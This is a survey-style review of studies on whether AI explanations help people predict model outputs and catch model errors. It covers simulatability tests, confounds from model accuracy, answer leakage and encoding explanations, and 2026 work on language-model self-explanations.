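People may need practice with explanations before they find them useful. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies from the 2024 review. Most of the studies never told participants whether their answers were right, which makes it hard to learn when an explanation is a sign that the AI is wrong. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they got both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the interval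 ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study varied feedback experimentally. Even when people working with a model do better than either would alone, explanations may not be the reason. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every review, and their participants outperformed both the model alone and people alone, including participants who saw only the model's confidence.

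### Ratings of trust and usefulness

Bansal and colleagues found that participants who saw an expert's explanations were more likely to rate the model's assistance useful than those who saw only the model's confidence, but were not significantly more accurate. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations rated the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for law questions.

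Ratings can also rise with the model's accuracy. In HIVE's agreement task on ImageNet, participants with GradCAM believed 70.8% of correct predictions and 55.2% of incorrect ones. At those rates, they would believe 64.6% of all predictions from a 60%-accurate model and 69.2% from a 90%-accurate one. A researcher who treated belief as a sign of clarity would conclude that the second model had clearer explanations. The effect is modest but large enough to reverse a close ranking.

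The clinicians in the DHInsights report were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment. That may be sensible for an expert, but it means a rating can reflect agreement with the answer instead of the quality of the explanation.

People's ratings of their own understanding seem to depend partly on how well they think they did. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning their score. People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they understood DINOv2's latents. But ratings aren't always misleading. Bell and colleagues' participants found the simple models more confusing than the black boxes, and the best task results also came from black boxes.

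Kim and colleagues also asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving. These answers show that participants valued explanations, but not that explanations would help them catch a self-driving car's mistakes.

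Researchers have also started to build user tools around sparse autoencoders. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents one called SAEfarer, whose pilot evaluation included a standard usability questionnaire. Usability ratings can help improve an interface, but they can't show whether seeing the latents leads to better decisions.

### Is usefulness the right test?

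Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. An insight is actionable if it leads someone to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, such as repairing a model or trusting it less. The explanation gain applies a similar idea to one decision, whether to accept an answer. Orgad and colleagues don't require all research to have immediate uses. Many of their examples concern developers, who may benefit from an explanation that doesn't help a lay user.

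Usefulness is still a narrower aim than understanding. In Lipton's pneumonia example, the model's risk estimates for patients with asthma were misleadingly low, and a doctor who raised them would have understood the model's flaw. But patients with asthma had died less often in the past records, so on those records the doctor's corrections would lower accuracy and the explanation gain would be negative.

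HIVE found that GradCAM heat maps helped people work out what a model had predicted, but not whether the prediction was right. When the model misclassified a bird, participants shown the heat maps identified the class it had chosen 53.6% of the time, but did little better than chance at identifying the correct class.

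## Can people predict the model, or only the right answer?

People can work out what a model has predicted without knowing whether the prediction is right, as HIVE's participants did with GradCAM. Conversely, a birdwatcher may recognise a bird but not know what a classifier will call it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore separately counts how often participants in a bird study picked the true species and how often they picked the species the model had predicted.

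*ConSim* (2025) describes the phases that most simulatability experiments follow. Participants first get a description of the task and may also get an explanation of the whole model. In the learning phase, they study examples with the model's outputs, and some also see explanations. In the test phase, they predict the model's outputs on new inputs. A control group goes through the same phases without explanations. In the counterfactual version, the new inputs are altered copies of inputs whose outputs participants have seen, such as a review with a word changed.

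### What people score by ignoring the model

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a participant ignores the model and just does the task. The participant is right with probability $h$, the model is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They give the same answer when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. The participant therefore matches the model at a rate of

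$$ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

| Model's accuracy | Participant right 95% of the time | Participant right 80% of the time | Participant guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 50% |

A participant who is right 95% of the time appears to predict the more accurate model much better (90.5% against 68%), having learned nothing about either. (With many classes, two wrong answers rarely coincide, so the rate is close to $ah$ and still rises with the model's accuracy.)

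The obvious remedy is to subtract the control group's score. This works if the explanations don't change how well people do the task itself. But explanations can teach the task, as when similar training pictures show people what a lorikeet looks like. If an explanation raises $h$ by $\Delta h$, the match rate rises by

$$(2a-1)\,\Delta h.$$

An explanation that raises people's accuracy on the task from 80% to 90% would make them match a 95%-accurate model 9 points more often, but a 70%-accurate model only 4 points more often. Subtracting a control group's score also leaves less room for improvement with accurate models. If the control group already matches the model 90.5% of the time, an explanation can add at most 9.5 points.

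Researchers can also choose test inputs so that the model is right on exactly half of them. The formula then gives 50% for any $h$, so teaching people the task no longer raises their score. But the formula assumes that people's errors are independent of the model's, and inputs that are hard for people are often hard for models too. Someone who is right on 98% of the inputs the model gets right, and on 80% of those it gets wrong, would match the model on 98% of the first group and 20% of the second. The average is 59%, not 50%, so a balanced test still needs a control group.

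Reporting results separately for the model's right and wrong outputs reveals the problem. If the participant's errors are independent of the model's, the participant who ignores the model scores 95% on the right outputs and 5% on the wrong ones, however accurate the model is. Someone who understands the model should do well on both.

The last remedy is to use a task whose answers people don't know. If they can only guess, they match any model half the time. But they may learn the task from the model's outputs during the learning phase, and when the model is 99% accurate, learning to predict it is almost the same as learning to do the task.

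### Five explanation methods on reviews and incomes

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal used both a baseline without explanations and balanced test inputs. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. Another predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy. Without balancing, a student who judged 95% of the reviews correctly would have matched the first network's answers about 78% of the time.

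They tested five kinds of explanation:

- *LIME* approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum, and shows the five selected words or personal details with their weights.
- *Anchor* gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network will very probably keep its answer.
- *Decision Boundary* shows a series of edits that would flip the answer.
- *Prototype* uses a modified network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored cases, and shows the closest one.
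- *Composite* combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the true answers and the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw each input with its true answer and the network's output, and predicted the network's output for an altered version of the input. They then repeated the test with explanations of the original outputs. Half of the alterations changed the network's output.

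The table shows how many percentage points students gained after seeing explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
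| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance, so even these two need to be replicated. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so several other methods could have real benefits too small for the study to detect.

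Students already scored well above 50% before they saw any explanations, despite the balancing. They may have learned from the examples or struggled with the same inputs as the network. A study that tested people only after they had seen explanations would have attributed all of that accuracy to the explanations.

The individual cases suggest why explanations so often fail. In one case where predictions improved, the network classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", so students could infer that the classification would stay the same. Of the six students who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, five predicted it correctly, up from three.

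In another case, the alteration replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. Anchor's explanation was that the network gives a positive answer when "bittersweet" is present. This doesn't tell a reader what happens when the word is removed, and only 7 of 13 students predicted that the network would change its answer.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings led to better predictions. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the 7-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

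*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a similar result from a 2018 study, in which heat maps did not help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about pictures.

### Learning a classifier's rule from heat maps

In Hase and Bansal's tests, the same students always worked first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have raised their later scores. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues assigned each participant to a single condition. They also left out the true answers, and they let participants look back at the learning examples during the test because Hase and Bansal's students had found these hard to remember.

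The study's 1,150 participants each completed three rounds of studying five pictures with a classifier's outputs, then predicting its outputs on seven new pictures. Most groups also saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. As a control, one group got maps of whatever was eye-catching in each picture, made without using the classifier.

The researchers chose three tasks:

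- A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. It was right on half of the pictures that participants saw.
- Another classifier told apart leaves from two plant families that differ in subtle features such as their veins. Few participants would have known the answers.
- ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. It too was right on half of the pictures.

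This is how often participants predicted the classifier's output, averaged over the three rounds:

| Heat map during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching areas | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
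| GradCAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

(Bold marks a significant improvement over no heat map.)

The husky result is strong evidence that explanations can teach people about a model. The classifier was wrong half the time, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf didn't help people predict it. People who saw GradCAM maps still predicted the classifier's answers correctly 82.5% of the time. Maps that didn't depend on the classifier didn't help, so the gain came from the information in the GradCAM maps rather than from having something extra to look at.

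The husky and fox classifiers also show that legibility can differ when performance is the same. Both were right on half of the pictures shown, but people learned to predict the husky classifier and barely learned to predict the fox classifier. The husky classifier followed a rule that anyone can apply after seeing it.

The leaf result is harder to interpret. If that classifier was mostly right, the maps could have drawn people's attention to the veins and taught them to tell the leaves apart. People would then have predicted the classifier better because they had become better at identifying the leaves.

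Colin and colleagues also compared their results with *faithfulness*, a common automatic score for heat maps. The version they used removes the pixels a map marks as most important and measures how far the classifier's score for its answer falls. A steep fall means the classifier used those pixels. Faithfulness did not explain why the maps failed on foxes. On the other two tasks, the methods that helped people least were among the most faithful. Six methods per task are too few to establish that faithfulness harms people, but the results don't support using it to predict how much a method will help them.

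A faithful map can still leave out what a person needs. Both kinds of fox have ears, and a map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the classifier uses their shape, size or colour. To test this, the researchers used a program that estimates how similar two image regions look to people. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from three tasks that differ in many other ways.

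### When every model is equally accurate

Another way to keep accuracy from affecting the results is to give people different models that are equally accurate. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, did this with decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks. They invented the data, and the inputs were numbers called $a$, $b$ and so on, so nobody could know the right answer from experience. Every model was at least 99% accurate, so any two trained on the same data must have agreed on at least 98% of the test inputs.

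The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of 930. Participants saw the whole model, either as a tree to follow or as a list of multiplications and additions to carry out. They worked out its answer for one input, then said what it would answer after a small change to that input. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

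| | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Models that behaved almost identically were thus very different to work with. An interpretability score based only on their accuracy would not have shown this difference.

Friedler and colleagues propose scoring a model by the number of operations a computer performs to run it on an input. In one of their trees, an answer five steps down takes 17 operations and one ten steps down takes 32. People took longer when the count was higher. With trees, they also made more mistakes as the count rose, but accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. The counts for those two types of model didn't overlap, so the study can't show whether people found the networks harder because of the extra operations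 or for some other reason.

At least higher accuracy can't raise this score. A model that makes better predictions with the same number of steps gets the same score.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had participants use lists of if-then rules to predict which foods would please an alien, or which drugs would treat one. Participants had no prior beliefs about aliens to rely on, and the researchers wrote the rules by hand, so the only correct answer was the one the rules gave.

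The researchers varied the rules in several ways and timed people who answered correctly. New intermediate concepts slowed people most, by up to about 20 seconds. For example, a rule might first define a combination of symptoms and then use it to choose a drug. Longer lists and longer rules added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same terms added a few seconds at most. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

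People were also slower when an intermediate concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out. This surprising result matters for concept bottleneck models, which rely on named concepts. But the names in the experiment were new to participants, whereas a radiologist already knows what "bone spur" means.

More than half of the 900 recruits failed the practice questions or were excluded for other reasons, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with logical rules.

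### Predicting a price and noticing that it is wrong

We might expect people who can predict a model to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The first two experiments used two models to predict apartment prices, one from two facts about each apartment and the other from eight. Participants saw either how much each fact added to the predicted price or only the price itself. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed almost only in how the model was presented.

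People predicted the model's price best when they could see the workings of the two-fact model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. They did worst when they could see the workings of the eight-fact model, which gave them so much to take in that they predicted less accurately than people who saw no workings.

Predicting the model better did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw how the simple model worked followed its advice no more closely than people who saw a black-box model that used eight facts. Following the advice more closely would have helped, because people's changes made the estimates worse on average.

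The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model doesn't adjust for this unusual combination, and the two extra bathrooms alone add $700,000 to its estimate. People who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct the price than people with a black box. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where people with no model did best.

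One of the two causes Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest is that participants had just written down their prediction of the model's price, which was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. For participants who understood the model, that number was too high. Participants with a black box often wrote down a lower number because they wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, and this led them to a better estimate.

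The other suggested cause is that seeing the model's workings distracted people from the apartment. The later experiments fit this explanation better. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing its workings no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, people didn't have to predict the model's price, but those who saw the workings were again worse at correcting it, so the number on the screen can't fully explain the effect. The difference between the groups essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms.

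Predicting a model's output and catching its errors also require different knowledge. People can predict the output if they know the model's rule, but to catch an error they have to compare the output with what an apartment is really worth. A simulation score therefore doesn't measure how well people catch errors, even when it measures their understanding of the model well.

### Studies from 2026

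Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the outputs of neural networks that judged wine quality or whether mushrooms were edible. Participants saw rules in the form of a decision tree, a list of weights, or both. Weights helped most with wine, where each measurement moved the answer steadily in one direction, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relation was less regular. Neither format was better in general, which may explain why earlier comparisons disagreed.

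People also found a tree's rules harder to remember than to read, so their accuracy fell once the tree was out of sight. This did not happen with weights. Friedler and colleagues' participants did best with trees, but they could see the tree the whole time.

In a preliminary study with 24 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues called the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that the students couldn't rely on knowing which mushrooms are poisonous. The students were asked to think aloud, and they used several strategies. Some students estimated the weighted sum, while others looked for the facts that contributed most. In the main study, estimating the sum worked less well when the numbers were large. Counterfactual questions were harder than forward ones, as Lage and colleagues had also found.

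*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a related follow-up question. People correctly predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up 61.4% of the time without its explanation and 63.4% with it. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

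The 2-point gain comes from about 700 predictions per condition, so it could easily be noise. The accuracy confound also applies, because these are general-knowledge questions. Hong and Roth told people to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own, but people can't easily set aside what they know. They grouped the results by question type, not by whether GPT-4 was right.

Even without explanations, people's accuracy depended heavily on the type of follow-up question. They predicted the model's answer correctly 82% of the time when the follow-up changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", and many expected the model to repeat its answer. Their accuracy was 36% when the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, and 40% with an explanation. Researchers could therefore make the same model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing different follow-ups.

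Some participants made worse predictions because an explanation was persuasive. One read an explanation that compared mail delivery with more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests the effect of faithfulness by varying the correctness of heat maps directly, whereas Colin and colleagues had to compare methods whose maps also look different. Participants learn to predict how an AI sorts graphs into Class A and Class B, using maps that overlap with the truly relevant part of the graph by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person sees only one level.

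The newer designs show more clearly when explanations help, but not that explanations have become much more useful to people. Many researchers have also begun to replace human participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations altogether.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

A model can be easy to predict because it does very little. A spam filter that never flags anything is useless, but people can predict it perfectly after a few examples. Less extreme models have the same problem. If a model answers "no" 90% of the time, a participant who always guesses "no" will score 90%. Balancing the model's outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, removes this advantage, but a developer can still get a high simulatability score by making the model cruder.

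People can also predict a model by rote. Participants in Friedler and colleagues' study carried out every calculation by hand, as Lipton's stricter sense of simulatability requires. Someone could do that perfectly and still be unable to say which input mattered most. Taking the model away before the test helps, because people then need at least a rule they can remember, but that rule may be shallow, such as expecting GPT-4 to repeat itself.

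The test inputs determine how much a correct prediction reveals about a person's understanding of the model. Suppose one person thinks the husky classifier recognises the animal, and another thinks it looks for snow. If every husky in the test stands on snow and every wolf on grass, both people will predict the classifier's answers equally well. Only a husky on grass or a wolf on snow can show which of them is right. In the pneumonia example, which Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues (2015), a doctor could be wrong about how the model treats every patient with asthma and still predict its output correctly for 95% of patients, if one in twenty had asthma.

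Conversely, someone can understand an important fact about a model without scoring much higher on a prediction test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their odd apartments after seeing that the model added $350,000 to its predicted price for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. This told them where the model would fail, but it would hardly have improved their score on a test with ordinary apartments.

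## Explanations that give away the answer, and tests with language models as readers

A reader can predict a model's output without understanding the model if the explanation gives the output away. For example, the explanation "the model chose B" would let anyone predict the output perfectly. Other explanations reveal the answer less obviously, sometimes in a code that only another program would detect.

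### Highlighted inputs that work as a code

Some methods explain a prediction by showing only a few of the inputs. One network, the selector, picks the pixels or words to show, and a second network, the predictor, determines the class from those alone. If the predictor is accurate, the selected inputs look like good evidence for the class.

Suppose the pictures show cats and dogs, and their corners are always blank. A selector could pick one pixel in the left corner for every cat and one in the right corner for every dog. The predictor would receive only that blank pixel, and the pixel's position would reveal the class.

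Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that networks do learn codes like this. They trained the published method L2X on small pictures of handwritten digits and let it show its predictor only one pixel of each picture. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3, so the choice of pixel can encode the digit. They also prove that training rewards this. If the inputs fully determine the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, a selector and predictor that learn together under a penalty for showing more inputs do best by showing at most one.

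To detect such codes, they train a separate model, EVAL-X, on examples in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each input. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible inputs carry no information about the class, and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. Given a blank left corner, it would have to guess. These are the results for the digits:

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
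|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Their own method, REAL-X, keeps selections from encoding the answer by training the predictor on random selections. They asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' selections on 50 chest x-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. EVAL-X, the automatic check, did little better than guessing on the x-rays when given the other three methods' selections, so in this case the check and the radiologists' rankings both put REAL-X first.

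An older check called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", trains a new model on the masked pictures. That model can also learn the code, so the blank corners would pass the check. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that heat maps carrying less information about a model can get better ROAR scores, and that processing a map without using the model often improves its score, because of a bias related to blurriness.

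The same trick works in text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a selector that outputs a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let $S$ be the set of selected inputs, $x_S$ their values and $Y$ the class. Roughly, an explanation is *encoding* if

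$$P(Y \mid x_S,\ S \text{ was selected}) \neq P(Y \mid x_S),$$

so that the choice of inputs is informative even after the reader has taken their values into account. With the blank corners, the right-hand side is one half and the left-hand side is 0 or 1. It follows from the definition that a non-encoding explanation contains every informative input that went into producing it.

That requirement excludes some explanations that seem reasonable. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. The level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which other evidence matters. If it is abnormal, a heart scan matters, and if it is normal, perhaps a chest x-ray does. A selector could show the scan for some patients and the x-ray for others without ever showing the troponin result. A doctor would then see real evidence but not learn that the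 model depends on troponin.

EVAL-X can miss this kind of omission. In one synthetic dataset, a single input determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X selected that input every time and L2X only 24% of the time, but EVAL-X was almost equally accurate on their selections (68.6% and 68.4%). Puli and colleagues prove that none of EVAL-X, ROAR and FRESH, a similar test for text, ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They propose a score that does, STRIPE-X, and use it to find encoding in explanations that a language model generated for the sentiment of film reviews.

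### Written explanations that contain the answer

Written explanations usually contain the answer, often as a by-product of giving a reason. For example, a model is asked what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. It chooses "exhaustion" and gives the weak reason that such runners are likely to be exhausted, which repeats the answer.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that about 85% of the explanations people wrote for a set of commonsense questions reveal the answer. The figure is about 97% for a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Discarding these explanations would leave very little to test, so the researchers try to control for the leaked answers.

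Their *simulator*, the reader that predicts the model's output, is a language model called T5. It makes three predictions for each example: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the explanation counts as leaking. For each group, leaking and non-leaking, the gain $G$ is the simulator's accuracy with both input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) is the average of the two gains:

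$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

In this invented example, 90 of 100 explanations leak:

| | Explanations | Input alone | Input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 70% | 100% | +30 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| All | 100 | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| LAS | | | | +5 |

Simulator accuracy is 25 points higher with the explanations than without them, and the whole gain comes from the ninety explanations that reveal the answer. The other ten made the simulator less accurate, and LAS gives the two groups equal weight.

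LAS reduces the benefit of leaking but doesn't remove it. An explanation consisting only of the letter "B" would get the same 30 points in the leaking group. Half the score can also depend on very few examples. On the sentence task, for instance, only about 3% of human explanations don't leak, and they determine half the score.

The adjustment greatly changes the results. On the commonsense questions, T5 predicted 92.3% of one system's outputs using that system's explanations, and 90.1% of human answers using human explanations. But the system's LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. The best system, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 10.3.

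Three of the researchers then took the simulator's place on 600 examples. In 78% of cases they agreed with T5 about whether an explanation leaked the answer, but T5 missed a fifth of the explanations they judged to be leaking. They agreed less with T5 about which explanations helped. On 159 examples, T5 was wrong from the input alone and right with the explanation. The researchers showed the same improvement on only 50 of these. On 104, the explanation made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the answer. The rank correlation between the human and automatic results on single examples was 0.29.

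Hase and colleagues also collected 902 quality ratings from crowd workers and found no clear relation between the ratings and LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could get the answer from the explanation alone, so asking people which explanations they like does not protect against leakage.

### Asking about a different question

Another way to reduce leakage is to have the reader predict the model's answer to a new question. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. An explanation that only repeated "yes, eagles can fly" would not help the reader predict the answer about penguins.

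Chen, Zhong and colleagues developed this counterfactual test for written explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A language model generates follow-up questions related to an explanation, and a reader decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. *Precision* is the share of those implied answers that the model being explained actually gives. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-ups and the model gives five of them, its precision is 83%. *Generality* measures how varied those six follow-ups are.

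GPT-4, for example, answered that a BLT might be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't. The explanation was factually accurate, but it gave a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

With people as the readers, average precision on general-knowledge questions was 79.8%, but Chen and colleagues had no comparison group that predicted without explanations. The models got 75.9% of the original questions right, so if the follow-ups were about as hard, people who knew the facts could have matched the models' answers nearly as often without the explanations.

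Other results suggest that precision does depend on the explanation. When Chen and colleagues made models justify an answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The models had originally answered all of these questions correctly, so the forced explanations also argued for something false. On another task, picking which of two replies people had preferred, the models were less accurate but precision was higher, at 89.0%. GPT-4 was the reader for that task, though, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 83.4%.

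People's ratings of how factual and coherent an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of therefore might not make the model more predictable.

The *ALMANACS* (2023) benchmark automates the whole test and includes a control without explanations. It compared four ways of explaining two small language models, including the models' own written reasons and two methods of scoring how much each part of the input mattered. None of the four improved on the control when averaged over all topics.

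### Self-explanations in studies from 2026

Newer models do better on at least one version of this test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions based on real records and asked questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Each follow-up case was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models predicted each tested model's answer to the follow-up, with and without its explanation of the original answer.

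To allow for how much the readers could already predict, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the readers' accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% gives an NSG of 30%. Every model's explanations raised the readers' accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and NSGs between 11.0% and 36.5%.

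An explanation could raise accuracy by reminding the reader of general facts, such as that heart disease becomes more common with age. As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same original answer:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
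| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than explanations from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models still achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Different models may weigh age and blood pressure in much the same way, so that an explanation of one is largely true of another. Or most of the benefit may come from information about heart disease. Swapping explanations can't distinguish between these possibilities, and only the first would mean that readers had learned much about the model.

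The averages also don't show how badly some explanations failed. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. But it swerved into the men when the men and women changed places.

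Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also swapped explanations between models. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5-mini predict three small models' answers to the second question in each pair. Reasoning a model wrote before answering the first question raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while reasons it gave after answering added only 3 to 4. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

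Some of that benefit looks like leakage. One follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and according to the reasoning supplied to GPT-5-mini, the passage doesn't mention any such office. That nearly gives away the correct prediction, which is that the model will decline to answer. A follow-up question prevents leakage only if it differs enough from the original.

The results are worse when the behaviour is surprising. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for unexpected model behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Readers had to say whether an edit like this would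 change the behaviour.

Explanations from the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, did not help any of the five readers. This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues' findings, because a patient record has only a handful of features and people know roughly which ones matter, whereas few people would think to blame the names "max" and "min" for a mistake. The model that makes the mistake may be no better at identifying the cause.

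Karvonen and colleagues also gave a strong reader, Claude Opus 4.8, access to tools that describe a model's internal representations, including sparse autoencoders with written descriptions of their latents. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. For one tool, the output explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

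### The result depends on the reader

Scores on all these tests depend on the reader as well as the explanation. Suppose an explanation brings any reader to 90% accuracy. A weak reader starting at 60% gains 30 points, and a strong one starting at 75% gains 15. NSG divides each gain by the room for improvement, but the weak reader still scores higher, at 75% compared with 60%. A researcher could therefore make the same explanation look more useful by choosing a weaker reader.

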